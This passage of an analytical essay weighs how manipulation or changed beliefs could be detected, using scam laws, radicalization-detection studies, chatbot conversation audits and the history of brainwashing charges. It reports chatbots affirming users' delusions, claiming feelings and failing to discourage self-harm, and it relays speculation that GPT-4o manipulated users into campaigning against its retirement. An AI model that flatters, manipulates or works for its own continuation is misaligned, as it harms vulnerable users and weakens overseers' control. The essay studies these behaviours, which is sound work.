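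Customers choose their trusted contact before any scam begins, which respects their autonomy better than letting the bank choose a relative. A minister could likewise name a colleague whom officials may approach if they worry about her adviser. This safeguard works only if the contact is independent of the manipulator, and a customer may already have named the relative who is exploiting them.

### Customers who won't believe it

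Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, allows the police to restrict the bank accounts of people who still believe a scammer after the bank, the police and their family have all warned them. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that the minister defending the law cited a 64-year-old woman who had given S$400,000 to a supposed lover. Victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of the scam cases the minister cited.

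In Singapore, a police officer can issue a restriction order if they reasonably believe that a person will send money to a scammer, withdraw cash for the scammer or borrow for the scammer's benefit (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, 2025). The police consider whether the person has already paid the scammer and is still in contact with them (The Star, *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection*, 2025). An order stops the person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit, including at bank counters.

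The government describes the orders as a last resort. Each lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of about six months. The person can ask for money for living expenses. They can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the commissioner's decision is final, according to *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025* by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

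The police had issued only 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, and the police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer. The other two had expired after five extensions, so at least two people were apparently still at risk after about six months. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved every request.

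The main objection to such orders is that adults are entitled to make foolish decisions with their own money. Someone may suspect that an online lover is lying and still think the companionship worth the cost. Defenders can reply that most victims have made no such choice, because they believe the lover is real. They can add that an order only delays a payment, which nobody could recover once it was sent. Their reply is strongest when the police can prove the deception, for instance by showing that the lover's photographs belong to someone else.

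Even people who accept the restriction may object to how it works. The officer who suspects the scam can issue the order without a judge, and the only appeal is to the head of the same police force. A member of parliament asked whether milder restrictions, such as spending limits or letting regular bills go through, could spare people from needing permission for each withdrawal. The government answered that banks would have to change their systems significantly, and that it had decided not to prioritise this.

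A customer's insistence that there is no scam can't be evidence that there is one, since a customer who wasn't being scammed would insist too. The police therefore need evidence about the payee. Someone who wanted to restrict the minister's powers would likewise need evidence about the company, however stubbornly she defended her bill.

### Finding out afterwards

Banks have an advantage over anyone testing the minister, because they often find out later which payments were scams. A bank can record the signs present at each payment, wait for customers to report scams, and then adjust its detector to give more weight to the signs that best predicted them.

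Banks often find out late, or never, that a payment was a scam. Frontier Economics cites a survey in which only half of victims sought a refund, and data from a claims firm suggesting that people take 18 months on average to report an investment scam. A detector trained on these reports may therefore learn tricks that criminals have already abandoned. Whether a payment was a scam can also be disputed. Of about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months of the refund rules, 301,500 qualified, and the rest included ordinary disputes with businesses over poor goods or services. Still, banks have hundreds of thousands of past cases to learn from, whereas a parliament might investigate one minister in ten years and could finish without knowing whether a company had manipulated her.

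Scam victims also tend to get clear proof that they were deceived. One woman interviewed by Which? had invested £3,000 because of messages that seemed to come from her sister, and learned the truth when she asked her sister in person. She had wanted to make money, and by that standard the payment was a mistake. Showing the minister the correct figures might lead her to a similar realization if the company had only given her false ones. But if it had changed how much she values liberty, there may be no fact that would make her regret the bill.

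Parliament could still borrow from the refund rules by making the adviser's supplier share the cost of any harm from manipulation, since British banks seem to have looked harder for mule accounts once they had to pay half of each refund. But a court could order the supplier to pay only if somebody first proved the manipulation, whereas a bank can usually establish that an investment firm was fake.

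## Detecting radicalization and belief change from language

Researchers who study radicalization look in people's writing for signs that their beliefs are changing, much as banks look in payments for signs of a scammer's influence. Parliament would have plenty of writing by the justice minister: twenty years of speeches and articles, and seven months of conversations with her adviser. Radicalization usually means coming to hold extreme views, especially views that justify violence. Some people radicalize because a recruiter manipulates them, but others do so alone or among friends who sincerely believe what they say. A program that detects radicalization therefore detects a kind of change in beliefs, whether or not manipulation caused it.

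Most of this research follows roughly five steps.

1. Collect dated texts by the same person.
2. Turn each text into numbers or labels, which researchers call features.
3. Arrange the features in date order to form a timeline.
4. Look for a sudden change or a slow trend.
5. Check the result against an outcome that other people can observe, such as joining an extremist forum.

A tester could look for a slow trend in the minister's writing by keeping a running total of small deviations, the same method that would track her answers to a questionnaire. As with the other tests, the tester would have no list of known victims to check the result against.

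### Turning text into features

Suppose the minister once wrote, "No decent state locks people up on suspicion." The table shows what three common methods would do with that sentence.

| Method | What the program does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Counts words from a prepared list, such as "suspicion" | It counts the word whether she is for or against detention |
| Similarity to questionnaire items | Measures how close the sentence is in meaning to an item such as "The police should be free to hold suspects without charge" | The sentence rejects the item but shares its subject, so it may score high |
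| Label from a language model | Asks a model whether the sentence supports or opposes detention | The model may miss irony or a private joke |

Labels of this last kind usually describe a stance. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a stance as the outward expression of a position on a particular subject. A stance differs from a mood, since someone who writes that they are sad Hillary Clinton lost is expressing support for her. It also differs from an attitude, which is a private evaluation. The minister might defend her party's policy publicly while privately doubting it. Most programs label single messages rather than people, mainly because researchers rarely have much information about the people. To learn what the minister values, a tester would have to combine many texts she wrote for different audiences.

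### Labelling a change of mind

A program that labels single texts well may still be poor at detecting change across many. *LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou et al., 2026) trained openly available language models to detect such change better. For each post, the model receives an instruction, sometimes a few labelled examples, the earlier posts in order, and the post to label. Training began with short counselling dialogues, moved on to Twitter threads about rumours, and ended with long series of mental health posts in which changes of mood are rare.

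The researchers scored the models with a measure called F1. It combines precision (the positive predictive value) with recall (the sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They averaged F1 across labels, so a rare label such as "change" counted as much as a common one such as "no change". A perfect score is 1. The table gives the best score achieved by any of five models.

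| Texts | What the labels mark | Without the training | With the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling dialogues | Whether a client speaks for or against changing their behaviour | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Twitter threads about rumours | Whether the balance of opinion switches | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Posts on TalkLife, a mental health network | Switches and escalations in mood | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Posts on Reddit | Switches and escalations in mood | 0.39 | 0.40 |
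| Reddit's Change My View forum | Whether a reply changed the author's opinion | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The training improved the score in 72 of 75 comparisons, but even the best models made many mistakes. Ali and colleagues used only models they could run on their own secure computers, because the mental health posts were private. A parliament would probably want to do the same with a minister's conversations, even if stronger commercial models made fewer errors.

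A "switch" in the rumour threads depends on how many posts support the rumour and how many deny or question it, so it can happen when new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. Change My View comes closer to what a tester needs. Its users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a mark called a delta to any reply that changes their view. But they asked for the arguments, noticed the change and announced it, whereas the minister might not be able to say when her view of detention changed or which conversation changed it.

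The program also drops the oldest posts first when a long record doesn't fit in the space available. After enough evenings, it would be comparing the minister's latest remarks with things she wrote after the adviser had already influenced her. This could hide slow drift, as could a baseline that moves with the person.

### Predicting who will join an incel forum

Several studies try to predict who will join online incel communities. "Incel" is short for "involuntary celibate", and the term goes back to a support network for lonely people of all genders, founded in 1997. In many later incel forums, men blamed women for their loneliness, and some members called for violence. Reddit banned its largest incel forum, r/incels, in November 2017. These forums are convenient to study because a member's first post is dated, and researchers can read what that person wrote elsewhere on Reddit before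 it.

Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying the Extremes*, started with 89 statements from published questionnaires on authoritarianism, nationalism, violent intentions, callousness and similar traits. A language model turned each statement into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for online posts, in chunks of 100 words. The researchers then compared each chunk with each statement:

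similarity = (p · q) ÷ (|p| × |q|)

Here p and q are the two lists of numbers. To get p · q, the program multiplies each number in p by the matching number in q and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of p and q, |p| and |q|, keeps the size of the numbers from affecting the answer. A result near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, and a result near 0 means they have little in common.

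The researchers scored about 880,000 texts on 89 measures. The texts came from a white supremacist forum, incel forums, magazines supporting Islamic State, political forums and ordinary Reddit users. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together, to reduce the 89 measures to 11 traits, including dogmatism, xenophobia, radical and violent intentions, and a "cold and calculating" manner.

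To test whether the traits predict who will join incel forums, researchers compared 82 people who later became regular members with 100 ordinary Reddit users. They measured success with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen future member a higher score than a randomly chosen other user. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect program 1. The AUC was above 0.6 ten months before people joined and rose to about 0.9 three to four months before.

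These results are hard to use in practice because the months are counted back from the date of joining. A moderator looking at a live account can't tell whether its owner will join in three months, in ten months or never. The estimates are also uncertain because they are based on only 182 people.

The trait scores can mislead because a text can resemble a statement without agreeing with it. A woman on a forum for female incels wrote that, if she ever had a job dealing with people, she would treat below-average people like herself especially well. The program gave her a high score for being cold and calculating. The researchers tried methods that check whether a writer agrees with a statement, but settled on similarity as a compromise between performance and the amount of computing required. The trait of national self-interest appeared in 60% of the ordinary Reddit posts and only 38% of the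 white supremacist ones. One Reddit example is a complaint about moving Oreo production abroad.

Future members' scores rose in the months before they joined and then mostly levelled off, so joining seems to come late in the process. The minister's first speech in favour of detention may also have come well after her view began to change. A tester who started with the weeks just before the speech could therefore miss the conversations that influenced her.

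### What happens at the true proportions

*The Radicalization Pipeline* (Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, shows how much the base rate matters. It compared 195 people who became regulars on r/incels with 293,098 who commented in some of the same discussions elsewhere on Reddit but never joined. Its program used how hostile each person's comments were, how hostile the preceding comments were, how active the person was, and whether they used incel slang.

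Because the two groups were so unequal in size, the researchers trained and tested the program on ten smaller samples with equal numbers of future members and other users. In these samples, about nine in ten of the best version's flags were correct (precision 0.913), and it caught about nine in ten future members (recall 0.887).

Bertani and colleagues don't report how the program would do at the true proportions, but their figures allow a rough calculation. With a precision of 0.913, there are 0.087 ÷ 0.913 false flags for every correct one. Because the groups were equal in size, the false-alarm rate must have been about

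0.887 × 0.087 ÷ 0.913 = 0.085, or 8.5%

If the program made errors at the same rates among all 293,293 people, the results would be as follows.

| | Future members (195) | Others (293,098) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | about 24,800 |
| Passed | 22 | about 268,300 |

Only 0.7% of the flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.5% to about 0.06%. Among all Reddit users, an even smaller share of flags would be correct, since people who had never had contact with these discussions were presumably even less likely to join.

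The flags would still carry some information, because a flagged person would be about ten times as likely as the average person in the study to become a regular. That could justify showing flagged users a helpline advertisement, which does little harm to the 24,800 who don't need it, but it would not justify reporting anyone to their employer or the police.

Even the 8.5% may be optimistic. The researchers collected about 519,000 comments by the 195 regulars, from before and after they joined, but only about two comments for each of the others. If the program used such unequal histories, it may partly have learned to tell long records from short ones. Measures of activity alone, such as how many comments a person had posted and in how many forums, gave an F1 of 0.75.

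### Checklists that people fill in

Police, prisons and probation services often assess suspected extremists with checklists that a trained person completes. Prisons in England and Wales use the Extremism Risk Guidance, which has 22 factors covering a prisoner's engagement with a cause, intentions and capability. Another tool, TRAP-18, has 18 warning signs, including fixation on a cause and "leakage" (telling someone about a planned attack). An assessor who interviews the person can ask what a strange remark meant, and may recognise a joke.

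Such tools are hard to test. Researchers can check whether two assessors give the same person similar scores, but they also need to know whether people with high scores go on to offend more often. That is very hard to show for extremist violence because it is so rare. If one in 200 assessed people later attacked someone, a study that followed 1,000 people for years would include only five attackers.

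Software can search for some of the same signs in far more text than an assessor could read. Lahnala and colleagues describe a 2014 proposal by Cohen and colleagues to have software look for leakage, fixation and identification with a militant cause, using clues such as "I will" and frequent mentions of an enemy group. An assessor could then evaluate the people it flagged. But if fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, assessors would spend nearly all their time on people who were never going to join a militant cause.

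### Searching AI conversations for distorted judgement

People's conversations with an AI are a record of what influenced them as well as what they said. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, searches this record on a very large scale, using a five-stage method.

1. The researchers took a random sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025.
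2. A small model removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 110,000 remained, or 7%.
3. A larger model rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: that the AI would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user was handing over value judgements to the AI, and that the user was handing over actions that depend on values.
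4. Where a risk was moderate or severe, the larger model looked for evidence that the distortion had really happened.
5. Software grouped similar cases and summarised them, so that nobody had to read private conversations.

To check the model's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the three risks and on four aggravating factors, such as the user's vulnerability. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would do so in every case except the severe ones. In a separate check, the small model had wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one of the seven scales.

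Severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In the cases the researchers describe, the AI typically confirmed what the user already suspected, for instance that relatives and government agencies were spying on them. The model flagged 0.048% of conversations in the sample for evidence that people's beliefs had actually become distorted, and 0.018% for evidence that people had acted against their own values. It flagged none in which the AI had actually distorted someone's value judgements.

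Such distortion may still have occurred, because the method depends on signs that a transcript may never contain. A false belief can show up when someone states it and acts on it, for example by ending a relationship over an imaginary plot. An action against someone's values shows up when they regret it, as when some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and came back to say "it wasn't me". To recognise a distorted value judgement, the model would need to know what the person valued before, or the person would have to notice the change and object to it in the same conversation, but someone whose values really had changed would have no reason to object.

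The researchers also couldn't properly test the instructions for finding distorted value judgements, because they found no real case to work with. They had refined the instructions for distorted beliefs and actions on a handful of real cases. The method's sensitivity to distorted value judgements is therefore unknown, and if it is zero, the method would find none however many conversations it checked.

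The study also treated every conversation separately. If the minister had talked with her adviser on 200 evenings, her conversations would have looked like those of 200 different people. She might not have scored high on any of them, because a high score for value judgements requires a user who keeps asking the AI what is right or wrong, and she could have asked only for facts and cases. A biased selection of facts does count as a risk to beliefs under the study's instructions, but the transcript wouldn't show what the adviser left out.

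User ratings would not have helped with detection. In a separate set of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave higher-than-average approval to those with moderate or severe risk and to those in which they had already adopted false beliefs.

### Delusional spirals

In some long conversations, a user and a chatbot build on each other's false ideas until the user loses touch with reality. Two 2026 studies of these "delusional spirals" use records of conversations that had gone badly wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations. Most of these people had reported psychological harm. Some believed they had made great scientific discoveries, and all of them treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. One died by suicide while messaging with it.

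The researchers wrote definitions of 28 things a message might contain, such as a delusional belief or a chatbot's claim to have feelings. A language model then checked each message against them, along with the three messages before it. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's agreement with the majority of human raters had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the humans. Agreement varied widely by category, and the kappa was only 0.08 for whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

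The researchers read every message the model had flagged in the two most sensitive categories. They upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). The users studied were in serious trouble, so violent thoughts were probably much more common among them than among chatbot users in general. A larger share of the flags would be wrong in that wider group.

The model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional, and found that the chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of replies. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these patterns are warning signs. Everyone in it had come to harm, and the researchers left out records without signs of delusion. They warn that their categories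 describe what happened to these people and can't be used to tell delusional conversations from ordinary ones, in which chatbots also flatter people. Because the model was given only three earlier messages, it could detect a delusional remark but not a slow change over months.

The other study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), tests chatbots instead of people. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, each about 20 messages long, from 18 people in the same collection. They gave these to newer models and recorded each model's reply at every point where the original chatbot had replied. Most models did better than the original chatbots, but all showed some of the harmful behaviour. Long conversations made several problems worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A regulator who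 tested the minister's adviser only in short conversations might therefore miss how it behaves after months of use.

A tester could replay the minister's conversations in the same way. If other AI systems answered her questions about detention with evidence on both sides and the company's adviser did not, the adviser would stand out. But the choice of conversations affects the result. When the researchers replayed theirs through GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original replies, it behaved in delusional ways in 50% of its replies, compared with 86% in the originals. They had expected a drop because they had picked conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next. If the tester picked the minister's most suspicious conversations, even an identical adviser would probably look better in the replay. Choosing conversations at random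 would avoid this.

### Joining a forum is not being manipulated

Neither study of incel forums examined whether anyone had manipulated the people who joined. Many people come to these forums because they are depressed, anxious or isolated, and find others there who describe the same troubles. Someone who went to r/incels to argue with its members could also count as a regular if they commented often enough in five different months.

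Bertani and colleagues found that, even before joining, future members took part in the same discussions as one another more often than other users did. The future members may have influenced each other, or similar interests may have led them to the same discussions. The researchers also point out that two people who comment in the same discussion may never have spoken to each other.

To learn to detect manipulation from language, a program would need texts by two groups who reached the same view, one through manipulation and one through honest thought. A program trained to tell incels from ordinary Reddit users can do well by recognising incel opinions and slang. A program trained the same way on politicians for and against detention would flag the minister for supporting her bill, whether or not she had been manipulated.

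Language also changes, sometimes because people know that others are watching. Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pathways to Radicalisation* that extremist communities develop new language so quickly that programs trained on older texts soon become outdated. A word list from 2017 would include "foid", an insulting incel term for a woman, but not whatever replaced it. These communities also communicate through memes, videos and podcasts, which a program that reads only text will miss. The researchers think machine learning is well suited to studying radicalization but urge others in the field not to concentrate on prediction.

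Coded language may explain an odd result on r/incels. After people joined, the share of their posts that a detector labelled as hate speech rose, but the share of their comments fell. Bertani and colleagues suggest that members may have expressed themselves more subtly in discussions. If so, a detector could find less hate speech even as a person's views hardened. Similarly, if the minister wrote less about "detention" and more about "protective supervision", a program that tracked only the older term would show her losing interest in the subject.

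People who only read leave no text. Bertani and colleagues date each person's entry from their first post or comment on r/incels, but some may have read the forum for a year before that. Part of what looks like an early sign of joining could then be an effect of reading the forum. The minister may also have read far more than she wrote. If she typed short, neutral questions each evening and read long answers about attacks, her own words might show no sign of change until she drafted the bill.

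## When the charge of manipulation is used against dissent

An opponent of the justice minister's bill could claim that her AI adviser has brainwashed her, without checking any questionnaires, logs or language models. Even if the accusation were true, it would move the debate from whether the state should detain people without charge to what has gone wrong with the minister. The writer C. S. Lewis criticised this move in the 1940s. He called it Bulverism, after an imaginary boy who learns to win arguments by assuming his opponent is wrong and explaining what caused the error. Lewis thought people should show that a view is mistaken before they explain why anyone holds it.

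### Why the charge is hard to answer

The minister's denial and her admission can't both be evidence that the company manipulated her, because the estimates after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer was, have to average out to the estimate before she spoke. An accuser makes this mistake by treating an admission as a confession and also counting a denial as support, on the grounds that victims always deny it.

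In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 officials who changed their position were manipulated. Suppose that 90% of those 20 and 99% of the other 980 would deny being manipulated if asked.

| Answer | Manipulated (20) | Honest (980) | Chance that the official was manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 18 | about 970 | 1.8% |
| Admits it | 2 | about 10 | 17% |

A denial slightly lowers the estimated probability that the minister has been manipulated, from 2% to 1.8%. A denial could raise that estimate only if manipulated officials denied the charge more often than honest ones, in which case an admission would lower it.

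Asking where a view came from is fair when other people have to rely on the speaker's judgement. If the minister asks parliament to trust her reading of secret intelligence, members need to know that a company with a stake in the decision helped her interpret it. If she publishes the evidence, they can check it themselves, and the company's role is mainly a reason to look for omissions. Concluding that detention is a bad policy because the company wanted her to support it would be the genetic fallacy. Her opponents' views also have origins, and an inquiry that examines only hers will find suspicious influences only on her side.

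### Reformers, agitators and foreign agents

Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included delusions about reforming society. Attributing their dissent to illness discredited it in the same way that attributing it to a manipulator would. Petro Grigorenko, a Soviet general, campaigned for the right of the exiled Crimean Tatars to return home. In August 1969 a panel of psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. A few months later, a panel at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow found a paranoid disorder with reformist ideas, and cited his uncritical attitude to his own conduct as part of the evidence. By that reasoning, he could seem well only by giving up his cause. He remained in confinement until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the country found no mental illness.

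In the American South, officials often blamed civil rights protests on "outside agitators", implying that local Black people would otherwise have been content. In April 1963, eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, called the city's demonstrations unwise and said outsiders were partly leading them. Martin Luther King replied in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that a local organisation had invited him, and that nobody who lived in the United States was an outsider anywhere in it. He also described the segregation and police violence behind the protests, which were wrong wherever the organisers came from.

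The FBI's suspicion of King was closer to the minister's case, because it concerned an adviser. Stanley Levison, a friend who helped King with speeches and fundraising, had earlier been close to the Communist Party. The FBI suspected that he was steering King on the party's behalf, and used this to justify wiretaps. The surveillance grew into a campaign to ruin King, and in 1964 the bureau sent him an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. In 1976 a Senate committee concluded that it had seen no evidence that King's advisers tried to exploit the movement for the party. The FBI had reason to ask about Levison at first, but it kept investigating without finding evidence for its suspicion, and nobody independent could make it stop.

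Russia has turned a similar suspicion into law. Since 2012, organisations that take foreign money and engage in loosely defined political activity have had to register as "foreign agents", a term that suggests spying to many Russians. A broader law that took effect in December 2022 dropped the requirement of foreign money. It covers people the authorities consider to be under foreign influence, and its definition of influence includes persuasion as well as coercion. A Russian persuaded by a foreign author's argument could in principle fit that definition.

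Georgia passed a law in 2024 that required organisations and media outlets with more than 20% of their funding from abroad to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power. Large crowds protested. Voters may have good reason to want to know who pays for a campaign, and they could find out from a register of payments. But the Georgian law also labels organisations as serving foreign interests, which a payment alone can't establish.

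### Brainwashing theory and new religions

The fullest record of what can happen when courts, parents and psychologists take the charge seriously comes from new religious movements. According to *United States v. Fishman* (N.D. Cal. 1990), the journalist and CIA operative Edward Hunter used "brainwashing" to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs. The researchers Robert Lifton and Edgar Schein then developed theories of "thought reform" and "coercive persuasion". By the end of the 1970s, as Melton recounts in *Brainwashing and the Cults*, many Americans were using brainwashing to explain the sudden rise of unfamiliar religions.

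Parents heard that their adult children were victims of techniques almost nobody could resist or reverse. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to kidnap their children and hold them captive until they gave up their beliefs. Others asked judges for legal control over their children. In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), a California appeal court overturned such orders against five young adults in Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. The court doubted that a judge could decide whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed someone without also judging the faith.

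The British sociologist Eileen Barker tested the claim that the Church's methods were irresistible, as she recounts in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011). She gave questionnaires to members and control groups, interviewed randomly chosen members for eight hours or more, and lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend residential workshops around London in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. An American study of 104 potential converts had very similar results.

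These figures refute the claim that the workshops could convert almost anyone permanently. They don't show that the 100 who joined did so freely, because manipulation that fails on most people can still work on a few. To find out whether the Church manipulated those 100, someone would have to look at what its recruiters told them.

The figures are a strong argument against kidnapping, since most converts would have left anyway. Barker found that people whose parents had them kidnapped often returned to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. In 1987, a court convicted a committee member of FAIR, an English group that warned families about cults, of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist he had tried to deprogramme.

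FAIR was not interested in Barker's results. Along with some of the media, it accused her of being a "Moonie" herself, or a "cult apologist" whom the Church was using. When she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, indignant listeners besieged the station. When she later testified against a guru, his lawyer told the jury that someone had likened her to a Nazi doctor at Auschwitz. Critics were now accusing Barker, as well as the converts she studied, of being manipulated, which made it easier to ignore her evidence.

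### What the American courts decided

In the mid-1980s, the American Psychological Association (APA) asked the psychologist Margaret Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. Singer was a leading supporter of the view that cults could overcome people's free will without force. In early 1987, before she had finished her report, the APA joined a legal brief that said her theory was not a meaningful scientific concept. The APA soon withdrew its name because it had decided to wait for the report before taking a position.

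The APA then rejected the report as lacking scientific merit and rigour. The Fishman court dates the rejection to October 1988, but the memo from the APA's reviewing board is dated May 1987. The board wrote that it had too little information to take a position on the issue. It found only that this one report had failed to make the case for brainwashing, though opponents of the theory sometimes cite the memo as proof that brainwashing does not exist.

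Steven Fishman's criminal trial tested the theory. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding courts by falsely claiming money from shareholder settlements. He pleaded insanity and wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify that the Church of Scientology had influenced his state of mind. Here the supposed victim himself alleged manipulation, and he stood to escape a conviction.

The judge excluded the testimony about thought reform. The side offering it had to show that experts in the field generally accept the theory, but the two sides had submitted equal numbers of statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists. The judge reasoned that an observer can infer that a mugger's knife overcomes people's will because almost everyone hands over money, whereas only some people give to a harmless beggar, and nobody can observe whether a particular giver acted freely. Singer and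 Ofshe said they could identify how much non-physical pressure would overcome a given personality, but the judge found no agreement that such pressure overcomes people's will or on how to measure it.

The ruling concerns what a jury may hear, so it doesn't establish that Singer was wrong. But her theory lacked a measure of influence that people who disagree about the verdict can accept, and any test of the minister would need one too.

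### Former members and a narrower theory

Some former members describe treatment that went beyond persuasion. Steven Hassan has written that the students who recruited him to the Unification Church in 1974 denied belonging to a religious group. He slept very little as a member and became estranged from his family. After he fell asleep at the wheel and crashed, his family arranged a deprogramming. He credits it with freeing him, though he later opposed forcible methods.

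How former members describe their experience may depend partly on how they left. Langone (2005) compares two surveys. In the earlier one, about 70% of the 426 people had been through deprogramming, and three quarters came from five groups. In his own survey of about 300 people from 101 groups, 13% had been deprogrammed and 60% had left without outside help. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left voluntarily, and only 9% said their group had duped or brainwashed them. Deprogrammers may have taught people to see themselves as victims, but the people whom a group controlled most tightly may also have been the least able to leave without help.

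The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower theory, in which brainwashing, where it happens, explains why some members find it so hard to leave but explains little about why people join. The high turnover that Barker found shows that most members could leave, but it can't rule out such control over a committed few.

Courts can also deal with harmful groups without deciding whether anyone's beliefs are authentic. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), two former members of the Unification Church said that recruiters had hidden the group's identity from them. The California Supreme Court let their fraud claims go to trial. Since 2015, English law has made it a crime to repeatedly control or coerce a partner or close relative, for instance by cutting them off from friends, when this has a serious effect on them. In March 2025, a Tokyo court ordered the dissolution of the Unification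 Church's Japanese branch because of how it had obtained donations. Investigators can prove lies, isolation and pressure for money with witnesses and records. For the minister, the equivalent would be evidence that the company hid its interest in detention or told the adviser to withhold counterarguments.

### Politicians who call true reports fake

Politicians can also use the charge to protect themselves. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether a politician gains by calling a true report fake. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, while 3,467 watched a video.

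In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or claimed the story was false. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays. The other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. The researchers invented these statements and told participants so afterwards. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each claim raised support compared with silence.

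| How people learned of the scandal | Claim that stressed uncertainty | Claim that blamed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant change | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and got no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either false claim. Even members of the other party became more supportive. Calling the story fake also worked better than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations, but it did not significantly outperform a plain denial. The advantage may therefore come more from denying the story than from mentioning misinformation. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

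People seemed to find video harder to dismiss, but the experiments ended in 2022, and realistic fake videos have become much easier to make since. The experiments also tested claims that a report was false, whereas the accuser says that the minister's mind is not her own. That accusation is harder to check than a quotation, which a fact-checker can compare with a recording.

Two other experiments tested which accounts people take for automated ones, or bots. In *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!* (2021), Wischnewski and colleagues asked 151 people to judge 24 Twitter accounts. Participants who knew Twitter well found accounts with opposing opinions more bot-like, whether or not the accounts were bots. In a study of 656 people, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots, while Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots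 for humans. People who dismiss opponents as bots may therefore sincerely believe it.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had said they needed more time and preferred GPT-4o's style. The company retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. More than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save it (Small, 2026).

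Some observers thought the model itself had produced the protest. In *abramdemski's shortform*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski relayed the view that GPT-4o was "brainwashing" ordinary people and that its "brainwashed minions" had got it back online. One commenter said the model had clearly orchestrated the campaign, because so many of the posts resembled its writing.

Others replied that upset users would naturally ask their favourite chatbot to help them write a complaint. The style is decent evidence of who drafted the posts, but not of who wanted the model back. Another commenter asked Demski to distinguish a model that plans to avoid shutdown from one that flatters people until they protest on its behalf. Demski agreed that he had blurred the two, but thought the episode still showed that an AI could have this effect.

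The worry about harm had a basis. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. But a product can harm some users while others have good reasons to want it. One of Demski's critics suggested that many people had simply found GPT-4o more emotionally attuned than its replacement.

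Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag during nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment, such as grief for a friend, and about 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model. Posts that referred to a loss of choice were more likely than the rest to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express attachment. When people complain that a company gave no notice before removing something they had paid for, others can assess that argument without examining the complainants' state of mind.

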